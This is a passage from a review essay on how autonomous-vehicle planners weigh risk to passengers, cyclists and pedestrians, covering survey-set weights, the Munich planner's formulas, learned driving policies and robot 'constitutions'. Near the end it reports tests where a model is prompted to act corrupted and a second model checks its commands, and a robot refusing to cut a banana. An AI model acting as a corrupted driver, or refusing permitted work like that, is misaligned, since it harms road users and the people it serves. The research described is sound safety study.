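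Philip Koopman and William Widen argue that comparing total risk is not enough. They would also require an AV to avoid negligent driving and to limit any transfer of risk to vulnerable groups. By that standard, a fleet with far fewer injuries overall could still be unacceptable if it injured more cyclists.

### Whether the public should set the weights

Krügel and Uhl argue that if society does not discuss how a planner such as the one from Munich should weigh risks, manufacturers will decide, perhaps without noticing. They suggest training driving software on the judgements of a representative sample or the results of a popular vote. They reason, as contractualists do, that imposing a risk on people is justified if those people have agreed that it is acceptable.

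They add that people can judge more fairly before a situation arises. A driver who is late may pass a cyclist too closely even though she thinks drivers should leave more room. An AV could still follow the principle she endorsed when she was not in a hurry.

But an average answer does not show that everyone affected agrees. If AVs followed the German results, people driving alone would repeatedly get less room than people in full cars, whether or not they had agreed to it. The sample was also mostly drivers, with 93% holding a licence and 78% driving at least twice a week. Cyclists received only slightly more room than a car with one occupant, and the difference could easily be due to chance. If such a survey set the weights, cyclists' safety would depend largely on how much room motorists were willing to give them.

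Majorities can also endorse unfair treatment. German law forbids an AV to act on the preference for sparing the young found in the Moral Machine experiment. Krügel's thesis reports the objections that some preferences may be racist and that surveys count choices without examining the arguments for them. Most participants also had little experience of AVs, so their views may change.

Public preferences may also be easy to influence. De Melo and colleagues told some of 200 participants that most people in earlier studies had chosen the wall when the pedestrians' risk was high, and told others that few had. Participants moved towards whichever choice they believed was common. If a survey were used to set the weights, a company could run an advertising campaign beforehand and present the result as what the public wanted.

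These are good reasons not to copy survey averages directly into a planner, but designers need not ignore the public. Legislators can first rule out unfair options, as Germany did with choices based on personal characteristics, and then use surveys to help choose among the rest. Even then, engineers would need answers to more precise questions. The German participants knew only that a collision was very unlikely and that moving closer to a car made a collision more likely. Their answers show which way they wanted the AV to move, but not how many extra collisions they would accept to prevent one death.

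## 2020 onward: planners that divide risk among road users

In 2020 the European Commission's expert group on connected and automated vehicles issued 20 recommendations. Its members included Jean-François Bonnefon, whose surveys had asked people whether an AV should sacrifice its passenger. According to Geisslinger and colleagues, the group considered dilemmas a limiting case of risk management. On this view, the same principles apply at every level of risk, from ordinary overtaking to a crash that is certain to hurt somebody. The group recommended "shared ethical principles in risk management" and did not think one principle would be enough. It also wanted cyclists and pedestrians to have protection similar to that of other road users.

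A planner can't follow such advice until somebody turns it into numbers. Geisslinger, Poszler and colleagues (2021) proposed a way to do this in *Autonomous Driving Ethics*, and it became the basis of the Munich planner. Geisslinger's doctoral thesis, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), refined it. One of the examiners was Derek Leben, who had proposed using maximin in unavoidable crashes.

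The Munich team worried that manufacturers would protect their customers by shifting risk onto other people. For example, an AV driving between a truck and a cyclist can make its passengers safer by moving towards the cyclist. The team compared this with bull bars, the metal frames on the front of some cars, which the European Union banned because they increase the danger to people outside the car. Unlike a bull bar, a weight in a planner's software is hidden.

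### From candidate paths to risks

The Munich planner begins with a route along the lane and generates many possible paths around it. It varies the car's sideways position and speed at the end of each path, then connects each end point to the car's current position with a smooth curve. Five positions and six speeds, for example, would give 30 paths.

Each path covers only two seconds, because Geisslinger found that looking further ahead took more computing time without significantly improving the planning. Two seconds is short for overtaking on a two-lane road. If the AV and an oncoming car each travel at 20 metres per second, they close 80 metres in that time. A car 100 metres away would therefore add almost nothing to the estimated risk when the AV pulls out, although the minimum safe distance at that speed under Mobileye's RSS model would be about 117 metres.

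The planner's neural network predicts other road users' positions at each tenth of a second from their recent movements, their neighbours' positions and a map. Each prediction has a most likely position and a bell-shaped spread, and the probability of a collision is roughly the share of this spread that overlaps the space the AV plans to occupy. If the spread is too narrow, a path just outside it looks safer than it is. Tolksdorf and colleagues, who used the same network, found that it often made physically impossible predictions and was overconfident, particularly about the first moments of the predicted movement. They replaced predictions that exceeded an acceleration limit with those of a simpler model.

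The planner then estimates how badly a collision would hurt each side. For road users A and B, with masses m, speeds v and an angle α between their directions of travel,

A's change in speed = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 × v_A × v_B × cos α)

harm to A = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁ × change in speed − c_area)).

The team estimated the constants c₀, c₁ and c_area from American crash records, separately for people enclosed in a vehicle and people who are not. The constant c_area depends on which part of a vehicle is hit. Suppose a 1,500 kg car moving at 14 metres per second hits a cyclist from behind. The cyclist is riding at 5 metres per second and weighs 90 kg with the bicycle, so the crash changes the cyclist's speed by about 8.5 metres per second. If c₀, c₁ and c_area are 4, 0.47 and 0, values invented for this example, the harm to the cyclist is about 0.5.

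In the crash records, impacts on the driver's side appeared more harmful than impacts on the passenger side because the driver's seat is occupied more often. The team made the formula symmetrical so that it would not undervalue people in the passenger seat. They could not adjust it for the number of people in a vehicle, which the AV does not know, so a full minibus counts as one road user. The Germans Krügel and Uhl surveyed, however, wanted AVs to give fuller cars more room.

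At each moment along the path, the planner multiplies each road user's probability of a collision by the harm it would cause. It then keeps the highest result for each road user. Adding the results would count the same danger repeatedly, because the moments are not independent. But keeping only the highest means that two seconds of danger to a cyclist score the same as a tenth of a second at the same level.

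The planner next sorts the paths into four validity levels: physically impossible, leading to a collision, above the maximum acceptable risk, and valid. It compares costs only among the paths at the best level available.

### Average risk, inequality and worst harm

The risk part of the cost function contains three terms that measure how a path divides danger, and a fourth that adjusts for responsibility. Without the adjustment, it is

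risk cost = w_B × average risk + w_E × average difference + w_M × (worst harm)^γ.

The average risk is the total risk divided by the number of road users. The average difference compares the risks of every pair of road users. The worst harm is the most severe injury that any collision on that path could cause, however unlikely the collision. The weights w determine how much each term counts, and the exponent γ, which is at least 1, shrinks the worst-harm term.

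The Munich team combines the terms because each can give terrible results on its own. Minimising average risk can put all the danger on one person. Minimising differences in risk would favour a path that certainly kills two people over one that exposes one of them to a 1% chance of a trivial injury and leaves the other unharmed. Minimising the worst harm would favour certain injuries of severity 0.99 to a whole crowd over a 1% chance of an injury of severity 1 to one person.

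Two ways of passing the cyclist show how the terms work together. The numbers are invented.

| | Squeeze past in lane | Cross the centre line |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to AV's passenger | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| Risk to cyclist | 0.010 | 0.002 |
| Risk to oncoming driver | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| Average risk | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Average difference | 0.006 | 0.002 |
| Worst harm | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The average risks are equal. Crossing the line divides the danger more evenly, but it could lead to a head-on crash, which has a higher worst harm. If all the weights are 1 and the exponent is 1, the totals are

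squeeze past: 0.004 + 0.006 + 0.5 = 0.510
cross the line: 0.004 + 0.002 + 0.8 = 0.806,

so the AV squeezes past. With an exponent of 30, 0.5 shrinks to about a billionth and 0.8 to about 0.0012. The totals are then 0.0100 and 0.0072, and the AV crosses the line. The choice changes at an exponent of about 25.

Geisslinger set the exponent empirically, to bring the worst-harm term into roughly the same range as the others. This makes technical sense, because a harm of 0.5 would otherwise swamp a risk of 0.004. But in this scene the exponent also determines whether the cyclist or the people in the two cars bear most of the danger. A high exponent also makes the term almost insensitive to moderate injuries. At 30, a crash with an even chance of causing a serious injury adds almost nothing to it.

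A maximum acceptable risk could make these totals irrelevant. If the limit for any one person were 0.008, the squeeze would exceed it and the AV would cross the line regardless of the exponent. If the limit were 0.004, both passes would exceed it and the AV would wait behind the bicycle, provided waiting was safe enough.

### Side effects of the averages

The equality term can make the planner choose a path that raises one person's risk and lowers nobody's. Suppose the cyclist's risk is 0.010, the passenger's 0.004 and the oncoming driver's 0.001. A second path is identical except that the oncoming driver's risk is 0.003. The average risk rises from 0.0050 to 0.0057, but the average difference between two people's risks falls from 0.0060 to 0.0047. If the two terms have equal weights, their sum falls from 0.0110 to 0.0103, so the planner would choose the second path.

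Philosophers call this problem levelling down. It disappears in these formulas if the weight on differences is less than half the weight on average risk. Two real paths will seldom differ in only one person's risk, but a planner with equal weights has the same bias whenever it compares paths.

Averaging also makes one person's danger count for less on a busy street. If only the AV and a cyclist are present, and the AV's passenger faces no risk, a risk of 0.010 to the cyclist adds 0.005 to the average. If the AV also detects ten people who are in no danger, the same risk adds only 0.0008. The average difference also shrinks to a sixth of its earlier value. The planner still ranks the two passes the same way on these terms, since both involve the same people. But the penalty for delaying the passengers stays the same, so the planner may reject a pass on an otherwise empty road and accept it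 when there are people on the pavement. Geisslinger and colleagues divide by the number of road users so that the terms have the same range in every scene. The maximum acceptable risk limits the effect because it does not depend on the average.

### A discount for people who create the danger

The philosopher Antti Kauppinen argues that when a crash becomes unavoidable, an AV should take into account how morally responsible each person is for creating the risky situation. In their 2021 framework, Geisslinger and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian who crosses on a red light. They thought it reasonable for her to bear more of the risk but had no way to calculate how much.

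The later planner gives each road user a responsibility value r, from 0 to just under 1, and subtracts that share of the person's risk from the average-risk term. It decides who has broken a rule by working out the area each road user can physically and legally reach in the time available. If a cyclist would have to leave that area for a collision to happen, she is responsible for it. A driver who hits the car in front is also responsible. Drivers of motor vehicles get a small value even when they do nothing wrong, because the mass and speed of their vehicles create most of the danger in traffic.

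The way the subtraction is written matters a great deal. In the 2022 preprint by Geisslinger and colleagues, the planner divides the sum of the risks by the number of road users but does not divide the discount. With three road users and a responsibility value of 0.5 for the cyclist, her risk enters the total with a weight of

1/3 − 1/2 = −1/6.

On their own, these two terms would make a path look better the more it endangered her. Geisslinger warns in his thesis that a badly designed discount could lead an AV to deliberately increase the risk to someone who had broken a rule. He divides the discount by the number of road users too, which gives her a weight of (1 − 0.5)/3 = 1/6. Her risk then counts half as much as an innocent person's, and increasing it never makes a path look better.

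The discount affects more than how risk is divided among road users, because the planner normally also weighs risk against comfort and mobility. Halving the weight on a pedestrian's risk therefore makes braking for her less worthwhile, even if braking would endanger nobody else. This goes further than Kauppinen's argument, which is about unavoidable crashes. The effect is particularly worrying for people who cross where they shouldn't, since a driver often has least time to notice them.

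Geisslinger and colleagues also hope that the discount will discourage pedestrians from stepping out in front of AVs and counting on them to stop. But a pedestrian would have to know about the discount and believe that it might stop the car from braking. Like the threats that Camara and Fox considered when they looked for ways to unfreeze AVs, this one works only if the danger is real.

Kauppinen recognises that responsibility can be complicated. A person may run into the road out of carelessness or to escape an attacker, and an AV would detect the same movement in either case. The Munich team accepts that its software will have too little information to tell such cases apart, and it leaves open how large the discount for each kind of violation should be.

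### The test in 2,000 simulated scenarios

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner on recorded traffic and on scenarios constructed to be dangerous. The 2,000 scenarios covered cities, country roads and motorways in places including the United States, Europe and China. The team compared its "ethical" planner with a "selfish" one that minimised only the AV's risk and a "standard" one that ignored risk.

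Most risks were close to zero with all three planners, so the team looked at the 100 highest for each group of road users. The two planners that considered risk did better than the standard one. The ethical planner exposed the AV to about as much risk as the selfish planner did. People outside the AV, especially pedestrians and cyclists, faced significantly less risk with the ethical planner than with the selfish one. They still faced more risk than the people in the AV, because a collision hurts them more.

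These results show that the planner redistributes risk as its designers intended, at least by its own estimates. They are weaker evidence that it prevents injuries. In the crashes that occurred during the simulations, vulnerable road users suffered similar total harm under the ethical and selfish planners. The team attributes this to errors in the risk model and the small number of crashes. Both explanations are plausible, but if the risk model is inaccurate, the estimated drop in risk is less reliable too.

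The simulated road users also kept to their paths whatever the AV did, so nobody braked for it or took advantage of its caution. Because of this, the team did not evaluate the responsibility term. It weighted the remaining principles equally, but only as an example. The test doesn't show whether these weights are fair or how the planner would behave with different ones.

In February 2023 the university said that the software would next drive on the street in its research vehicle, EDGAR (TUM, 2023). In his thesis, accepted in April 2024, Geisslinger again evaluated the planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios. Road tests would be particularly useful for checking the predictions, because real cyclists react to the car behind them and sensors sometimes miss cyclists.

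### Risk from other people's point of view

Tolksdorf and colleagues object that the Munich planner calculates everyone's risk from the AV's point of view. They say it ignores differences in likely injuries and in how well people can predict each other. The criticism about injuries is too strong, since the Munich formula assigns more harm to a cyclist than to the driver who hits her. But it uses one collision probability for both, even if the driver can see the cyclist clearly and the cyclist doesn't know the car is there.

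Their own planner can minimise three costs. The egoistic cost uses the risks as the AV estimates them for itself. The altruistic cost uses the AV's estimate of how the risks look to other road users. The collective cost is the average:

collective cost = (egoistic cost + altruistic cost) / 2.

To calculate the altruistic cost, the AV assumes that other people expect it to follow its planned path but are unsure how closely. The less certain they are, the more widely the possible collisions spread. In one simulation, the AV had to merge with a line of cars. When it assumed the other drivers could predict its movements well, it accelerated into a narrow gap between the first two cars. When it assumed they were less certain, it slowed down and took a larger gap behind the second car.

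Tolksdorf and colleagues ran 683 scenarios, with 547 at a T-junction, 71 at a merging point and 65 on a recorded stretch of an American motorway. They tested three levels of uncertainty for the altruistic and collective planners. Compared with the egoistic planner, the collective one lowered the risk cost for each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3% and raised the AV's own by 7.5% to 8.7%. At the T-junction, the AV covered about 1% less distance on average, so its passengers lost little time.

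The altruistic planner had the worst overall results. It put the AV in much more danger than the collective planner did, without consistently making other people much safer. This counts against the idea that an AV behaves ethically if it gives no weight to its passengers' risk. Passengers are road users too, and in a collision between two cars, a path dangerous for one is often dangerous for the other.

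The collective planner was likely to do well on total collective cost, because it was designed to minimise it. The better evidence for the planner is that the AV gave up so little to lower other people's risk. However, Tolksdorf and colleagues chose the levels of uncertainty by hand, because models of how people predict an AV are still at an early stage. They also assumed that people's expectations were right on average, which does not fit a cyclist who wrongly expects the car behind her to wait.

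It is also unclear how far these percentages represent injuries. In the simulations, the other vehicles did not react to the AV, so a driver's uncertainty about what it would do could not make a collision more likely. Reducing that uncertainty may spare the driver a fright, and in real traffic it could prevent a dangerous reaction, but this experiment could not measure that benefit. None of the three settings was mainly about cyclists or pedestrians, who have the most to gain from a planner that considers their point of view.

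### The rules inside the estimate

The Munich planner has several rules that its calculations cannot override. Its harm formula leaves out age and sex, in line with the legal ban on weighing people by personal characteristics. It also leaves out property damage, so no amount of damage to a parked car can justify even a small risk to a person. The responsibility value can never reach 1, so everyone's safety always counts for something. People set these rules in advance, and better data or a faster computer would not change them.

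The maximum acceptable risk is a rule too, but its effect depends on an estimate. If the planner underestimates the danger of passing a cyclist, the pass will look acceptable even though the real risk is above the limit. A rule that required a 1.5-metre gap would depend only on the AV measuring the gap correctly, not on predicting what the cyclist might do. The risk limit, however, can respond to circumstances a fixed distance ignores, such as speed or a wobbling cyclist. Designers could use both, with the fixed distance as a safeguard against a bad prediction.

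Geisslinger and colleagues do not propose a value for the limit. They suggest human driving as a first indication, but think that people will accept AVs only if they are much safer than human drivers. Even with a limit on each path, the total risk can still be high, because a fleet can repeat an acceptable risk millions of times.

Combining principles does not settle the conflicts between them. Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) criticised the Munich planner in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*. According to Tolksdorf and colleagues' summary, they argued that the planner takes some ethical principles out of context and that these principles can conflict in some situations. For example, the equality principle favours one way of passing the cyclist, while the worst-harm principle favours the other. The Munich team can fairly reply that people's moral principles also conflict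 and that weights at least make the compromise visible, but the weights do not show why a particular compromise is right.

Treating dilemmas as a limiting case of risk also doesn't avoid answering them, because the weights that engineers choose for ordinary driving determine what the AV does in a trolley problem, whether or not anyone has discussed it. Geisslinger and colleagues applied their 2021 framework to a choice between killing one person and killing five. The total risk was 1 or 5, while the equality and worst-harm terms were the same for both options, so any positive weight on total risk makes the AV kill the one. If the five would each suffer a harm of only 0.2, the totals are equal and the other two terms favour hitting the five. The framework also leaves out the difference between intervening and letting the trolley run on, because an AV has no preset track.

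Paulo and Kirchmair's book on moral dilemmas and self-driving cars, reviewed by Hölzer (2025) in *Enter Technico*, holds that "we the people have to decide" whom to save. The Munich team also wants all road users to agree on the weights. Geisslinger designed an online survey for this purpose, with nine questions that each offer two ways of dividing risk. A respondent's answers yield weights for average risk, equality and worst harm, but combining different people's weights still requires deciding whose views count.

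Some researchers would let each owner choose how the car divides risk. Geisslinger and colleagues describe a proposal by Giuseppe Contissa and colleagues for an "ethical knob" that passengers could turn from altruist to egoist, with a higher insurance premium for settings that favour themselves. Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller use game theory to argue that a single compulsory setting would be better for society. The premium might discourage selfish settings, but it would also let wealthier passengers pay to move risk onto others, such as cyclists, who would have no say in the setting and would not receive the premium.

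## 2023 onward: driving policies learned from feedback

An "ethical knob" works only if the car's software contains a weight it can adjust. The Munich planner has such weights because engineers wrote its cost function by hand. Other AVs rely on a neural network that learned to drive from recordings, simulated drives and people's judgements of how well the car behaved. Such a network has millions of internal numbers, and usually no single one represents a cyclist's safety or a passenger's time.

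### What Waymo's cars learn and what people still write

Tsui (2026), in *ML at Waymo*, outlines the large network behind the robotaxi company's software. One part combines data from cameras, radar and laser scanners, another is a vision-language model, which processes both images and text, and a third produces driving actions and predicts what other road users will do. Waymo builds its Driver, Simulator and Critic on this network. *Waymo AI*, a personal write-up of the company's account, describes this as one large reinforcement learning problem, in which the Driver is the policy, the Simulator is its environment and the Critic supplies the reward. The cars run smaller copies of the models, which learn from the large ones.

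The simulator is partly learned too. Waymo (2026) describes a simulation that starts from a real event and continues with model-generated camera and laser images as the car evades a vehicle driving the wrong way. This lets a policy practise situations too dangerous to stage, but the value of the practice depends on how realistically the simulated people behave. If simulated cyclists never wobbled, for example, close passes would look harmless during training.

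People still write the acceptance criteria for new software. *Waymo AI* reports that a separate validator also checks the Driver's output, but only presumes that the validator is not learned. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, argues for more than a single network and says that competitors' growing reliance on "end-to-end" systems, in which one network turns sensor data into driving, introduces risks. Even the largest models still produce false output, and a car cannot undo the mistakes that result. Waymo has a commercial interest in this argument, but the point about irreversible mistakes is right.

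### Copying drivers

The simplest way to train a driving policy is to adjust a neural network until it closely imitates what recorded drivers did in the same situation. If half the drivers stayed behind a cyclist and the other half moved out two metres to pass, a network trained to minimise the squared error in its sideways position will move out one metre, a close pass that none of the drivers made. Engineers can avoid this by having the network predict a probability for each manoeuvre. But if 30% of the recorded drivers passed too closely, an accurate copy will give close passes a probability of 30%.

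*A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) defends learning from people on the assumption that most human behaviour is ethical, whatever goal people are pursuing. Its method combines a policy learned from people with one trained by reward, so that engineers don't have to write down every minor norm. This is reasonable for norms that almost everyone keeps, such as not driving on the pavement, but it works badly for common bad habits, such as rolling through stop signs, because recordings of human behaviour don't mark which habits are bad.

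The frequency of different examples also affects what a network learns. *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making* (Abel, MacGlashan and Littman, 2016) discusses a network that Marcello Guarini trained on dilemmas labelled permissible or impermissible. If one person appeared in the examples more often than another, the network could learn different moral rules for the two. Similarly, a driving policy trained mostly in places with few cyclists might, without anyone intending it, treat cyclists worse than drivers.

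### Learning what people value

Abel and colleagues wanted a machine to learn what people value while it acts. They objected that a rule-based robot cannot account for a moral consideration missing from its rules. Their alternative uses the kind of decision process that Thornton used for a pedestrian's hidden intention, but here the hidden fact is which outcomes are morally good.

They illustrate it with a deliberately absurd problem by Stuart Armstrong. An agent thinks it equally likely that baking cakes is right and that killing people is right. Baking a cake is worth 1 if baking is right, killing three people is worth 3 if killing is right, and the wrong choice is worth 0. The agent can also ask someone, at no cost. The expected values are

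bake: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5
kill: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 3 = 1.5
ask, then act: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2,

so the agent asks. If it could not ask, it would kill, because the example attaches no penalty to killing by mistake.

In their second example, a robot has to fetch an object from a room that may be on fire, without knowing whether its owner cares more about the object or the robot. If there is a fire, the long route is worth 5.7 whichever she prefers. The short route is worth 6.5 if she prefers the object and −11 if she prefers the robot. Asking costs 0.5. Abel and colleagues conclude that the robot should ask. But if both preferences are equally likely, asking is worth

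(6.5 + 5.7) / 2 − 0.5 = 5.6,

which is slightly less than taking the long route without asking. On these values, asking is worthwhile only if the robot already thinks there is more than a 62.5% chance that she prefers the object. Whether anybody consults the owner depends on the half point that the designers charged for the question.

An AV cannot ask a cyclist anything, so it has to learn people's values beforehand. Abel and colleagues suggest inferring these from people's behaviour, as Schwarting and colleagues later did with recorded drivers, or from people's feedback on what the machine does. They leave open whether one person should teach the machine and take responsibility for it, or whether the machine should combine many people's preferences. In a commercial fleet, the company decides whose driving and whose feedback go into training.

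### A limit on expected harm

A policy trained only with rewards has the same weakness as a single cost function, because enough saved time can outweigh a danger. Constrained reinforcement learning separates the two. The policy should

maximise J, provided that D ≤ limit,

where J is the expected total reward and D is the expected total harm cost. Training software usually handles the limit by maximising

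J − λ × (D − limit).

The multiplier λ starts at zero or a small number. It rises when D is above the limit and falls when D is below it, but never drops below zero.

Suppose a fast policy has a reward of 10 and a harm cost of 2, a careful policy has a reward of 8 and a harm cost of 0.5, and the limit is 1. With λ at 0, the fast policy wins by 10 to 8, but it breaks the limit, so λ rises. Once λ reaches 1.5, the scores are

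fast: 10 − 1.5 × (2 − 1) = 8.5
careful: 8 − 1.5 × (0.5 − 1) = 8.75,

and the careful policy wins. Engineers therefore do not have to decide how much delay one unit of harm is worth. They decide how much harm is acceptable, and training finds the weight.

However, the limit applies to the average harm cost. A policy that drove fast a third of the time and carefully otherwise would have a harm cost of exactly 1 and a reward of about 8.7. That reward is higher than the reward for always driving carefully, but people who met the car on a fast drive would face a harm cost of twice the limit. The Munich planner's maximum acceptable risk is stricter in this respect because it applies to every path.

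A limit on average harm can also allow rare, severe harm. Suppose the limit is 0.001 per drive. One policy causes a minor bump, with a harm of 0.008, in one drive out of 10. Another causes an injury with a harm of 1, the maximum, in one drive out of 1,250. Both average 0.0008, so both satisfy the limit.

Engineers can instead limit the average over the worst drives, a measure called conditional value at risk. Over the worst 0.1% of drives, the first policy averages 0.008 and the second 0.8. But a disaster has to occur in training before it can enter the calculation, and a thousand simulated drives with the second policy have about a 45% chance of containing no disaster.

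### An ethics-aware policy from Dresden

*Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025) applies constrained learning to city traffic. At the upper level of its system, EthicAR, a learned policy chooses a sideways position, a speed and a time of up to two seconds for reaching them. At the lower level, hand-written formulas turn these choices into a smooth path, and two standard controllers steer and adjust the speed. The policy receives data on up to eight vehicles and four pedestrians or cyclists. It also has a memory, so other road users' earlier movements can affect its choices.

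The harm cost uses the Munich planner's three risk terms, which Li and Okhrin weighted equally at 3.33 each. The reward is also hand-written, with 25 points for reaching the destination, minus 10 for hitting a vehicle, and minus 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist or for leaving the road. By these final scores alone, hitting a pedestrian is no worse than leaving the road and hitting another car is better, so the separate harm cost has to correct this.

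In ordinary driving, the harm cost is almost always near zero but occasionally spikes. EthicAR therefore stores past moments and trains more often on those where its forecasts of reward or harm were badly wrong. If the harm forecast is off by 5 and the reward forecast by 1, the moment gets a priority of about 4.3, compared with about 0.8 if the harm forecast is correct and the reward error is the same. A correction reduces the effect of each extra repetition on the network. This replay helps the policy learn about rare dangers sooner, but it doesn't give a rare disaster more weight in the average that the limit controls.

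Li and Okhrin trained each version for 1.5 million steps of 0.1 seconds, or about 42 hours of simulated driving. They trained the policies on 1,300 traffic scenes from Waymo's public recordings and tested them on 75 others. "Ethical" versions counted everyone's risk, and "selfish" ones only the AV's. The table gives average risks with the limit set at 0.6, though the limit did not apply to the last two policies.

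| Policy | Risk to the AV | Risk to others |
|---|---|---|
| EthicAR, ethical | 0.029 | 0.071 |
| EthicAR, selfish | 0.041 | 0.099 |
| Ethical, without prioritised replay | 0.049 | 0.165 |
| Ethical, without memory | 0.046 | 0.213 |
| Ethical, harm cost subtracted from reward | 0.045 | 0.158 |
| No harm cost | 0.082 | 0.398 |

The ethical version of EthicAR exposed others to 82% less risk than the policy with no harm cost. In one test scene, the car follows a cyclist on a two-lane road with congested oncoming traffic. The policy with no harm cost tried to overtake through a small gap, as did the versions without replay or memory, while EthicAR stayed behind the cyclist.

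Some of the wider conclusions are less secure. Li and Okhrin write that considering other people also made the AV itself safer than the selfish version did. That was true at limits of 0.6 and 0.75, but at 1.0 the risk to the AV was lower in the selfish version, 0.025 against 0.031. They also write that tightening the limit reduced the risk to others in both modes, but in the selfish version this risk rose from 0.119 to 0.157 before falling to 0.099. Results also varied a great deal between scenes, with a standard deviation of 0.074 for the figure of 0.071.

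The test was run entirely in simulation and assumed that the car detected everything correctly. The software calculated the harm cost from the paths that pedestrians and cyclists later took, with some random noise added, which is information no car on a road has. As in the Munich team's test, the same risk formula was used to shape the driving and to evaluate it, so the results are weaker evidence about injuries.

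### The same weights with different results

In the table, the ethical EthicAR and the versions without replay or memory had the same harm cost, weights and limit, yet the risk to others ranged from 0.071 to 0.213. Without memory, the ethical version put more risk on other people than its selfish counterpart did (0.213 against 0.158). This matters for accountability because an investigator could not tell from the training formula alone whether the policy had learned the balance the engineers intended.

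Goodall's claim that risk management leaves a traceable calculation therefore does not apply to a learned policy. With the Munich planner, an investigator can recalculate the score of each path that the car rejected. With a learned policy, she would have to run the software through many versions of the scene. If the car waited behind the cyclist when passing would save ten seconds, but passed when it would save twenty, with the same passing distance in both cases, she could estimate how much time the car must save before it will put the cyclist at that risk. Her estimate might not hold on a different road.

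Some systems, such as the Waymo network that Tsui describes, can output rationales in words. Zablocki (2025), in *Explaining vision-based driving models*, distinguishes an interpretable explanation, which people can understand, from a faithful one, which accurately reflects how the model works. An explanation such as "slowing for the cyclist" is easy to understand but might be false. Engineers can test it by removing the cyclist from the recorded scene and running the software again. If the car still slows, something else was responsible.

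Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024) tested explanations on a real car in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, which Nature published in September 2026. The team, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the AV company Motional, added a network that links a learned planner's behaviour to concepts that people understand. With these explanations, the person behind the wheel could better predict what the car would do and adjust her own behaviour. This is useful in a test car, where someone can take over, but a robotaxi has nobody behind the wheel to warn. Predicting that a car will pass a cyclist closely also does not show whether it gave the cyclist's safety enough weight.

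Sanchi (2026), in *Rethinking Explanations through the Law*, a doctoral thesis on AVs in the European Union, argues that regulation must support explainable driving because gaps in the law could leave vehicles opaque and unpredictable. Law can require companies to keep sensor data and the exact software version, so that investigators can rerun a crash with small changes, but it cannot make an explanation reflect how the software actually reached its decision.

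Logs are also more informative when the software produces intermediate results. Uber's software recorded a label for the woman at each moment, so investigators of the Tempe crash could see that the label kept changing. A single network that turned images directly into steering might have no label to record. Waymo's network makes predictions about other road users, which investigators can compare with what happened, even if they cannot follow every step from prediction to action.

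### Separate checks on a learned policy

A hand-written check can limit what a learned policy does without explaining why the policy does it. The policy proposes a path, and separate software rejects it if, for example, it breaks a formal safe distance or passes within 1.5 metres of a cyclist. Engineers can inspect and test this check on its own, but they also have to provide a fallback for when a path is rejected, such as braking in the lane. The check doesn't affect choices among the paths it allows, so the policy still decides how long to wait behind the cyclist and how much more than 1.5 metres to leave.

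Checking a learned policy's proposed paths gives much less protection if the policy and the check fail for the same reason. Suppose the policy proposes a dangerous path once in 10,000 encounters and the check misses one dangerous path in 100. If the failures are independent, a dangerous path gets through once in a million encounters. If half of the dangerous proposals happen because the sensors missed a cyclist, and the check relies on the same sensors, a dangerous path gets through about once in 20,000 encounters. Waymo builds its Driver and Critic on one network, which raises a similar concern during training because the Critic might overlook some of the Driver's mistakes. Independent tests can reduce that risk.

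### Written constitutions for robots

A kitchen robot can do harm without coming near anyone, for instance by putting a soft toy on a hot stove, so a distance limit would not prevent this. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) instead uses a "constitution" of rules written in plain English. The researchers give a vision-language model the constitution, a picture and an instruction, and ask whether the instruction violates the constitution.

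Most of their constitutions come from data. Starting with an image of an ordinary home or office, a model suggests a change that would make the scene dangerous, such as adding a small child or a chainsaw, and an image generator makes the change. The model then writes safe and unsafe instructions for the new scene, and a rule against the unsafe ones. One rule reads "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being." Software combines many of these rules, leaving out duplicates and any that conflict with earlier ones.

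It can then invent a case where each rule fails and amend the rule to handle that case. For example, Asimov's First Law might stop a robot from performing life-saving surgery because surgery injures the patient. The amended law requires the robot to minimise harm. This is more sensible, but it replaces a prohibition with a comparison of harms, which the robot has to estimate.

Sermanet and colleagues measured how often the model's judgments about which instructions were undesirable matched people's. In another test, they prompted the model to swap good and bad but still follow its constitution, to imitate a model that someone had corrupted.

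| Constitution | Characters | Ordinary test | Swapped values | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Asimov's laws after ten rounds of amendment | 1,101 | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
| Short "good person" rule, amended once | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% | 75.1% |
| Best generated constitution | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

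The headline improvement, from 58.6% to 84.3%, comes almost entirely from the test with swapped values. In the ordinary test, the best generated constitution added only about 4 percentage points, and a rule less than a hundredth as long did slightly better. The comparison also favours constitutions because, when the model had none, the researchers asked it whether an instruction was undesirable, which they concede is more ambiguous than asking whether it breaks a written rule. They also compared 339 constitutions on the same questions, so the best one's score probably includes some luck.

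A detailed text seems to help when the model is unreliable. A rule about being good depends on the model's idea of goodness, whereas "do not leave the fenced area" hardly does. Amendment raised one generated constitution's average from 68.7% to 80.6%, but ten rounds made Asimov's laws worse.

The team also tested constitutions on commands for a self-driving vehicle, such as hitting a pedestrian or ignoring a stop sign. They assumed that an attacker had corrupted the main model and had a second model check its commands. With some constitutions, the second model judged all seven cases correctly. It also did so without a constitution when the researchers asked it to reason step by step and warned it that the situation was real. Seven cases are too few to show much, because a checker that was right only two times in three would still have about a 6% chance of judging them all correctly.

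Sermanet and colleagues say their constitutions are for research, not for uses that require safety guarantees. The longest ones also slow the model down, and delays matter more in driving than in kitchen tasks. In a live demonstration, the model refused to let someone cut a banana because it classed the banana as a fragile item protected by the constitution. People can read that rule and quickly add an exception for food, but they would need more testing to find out what else the model counts as fragile.

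## Laws and arguments to 2026 on who answers for an accepted risk

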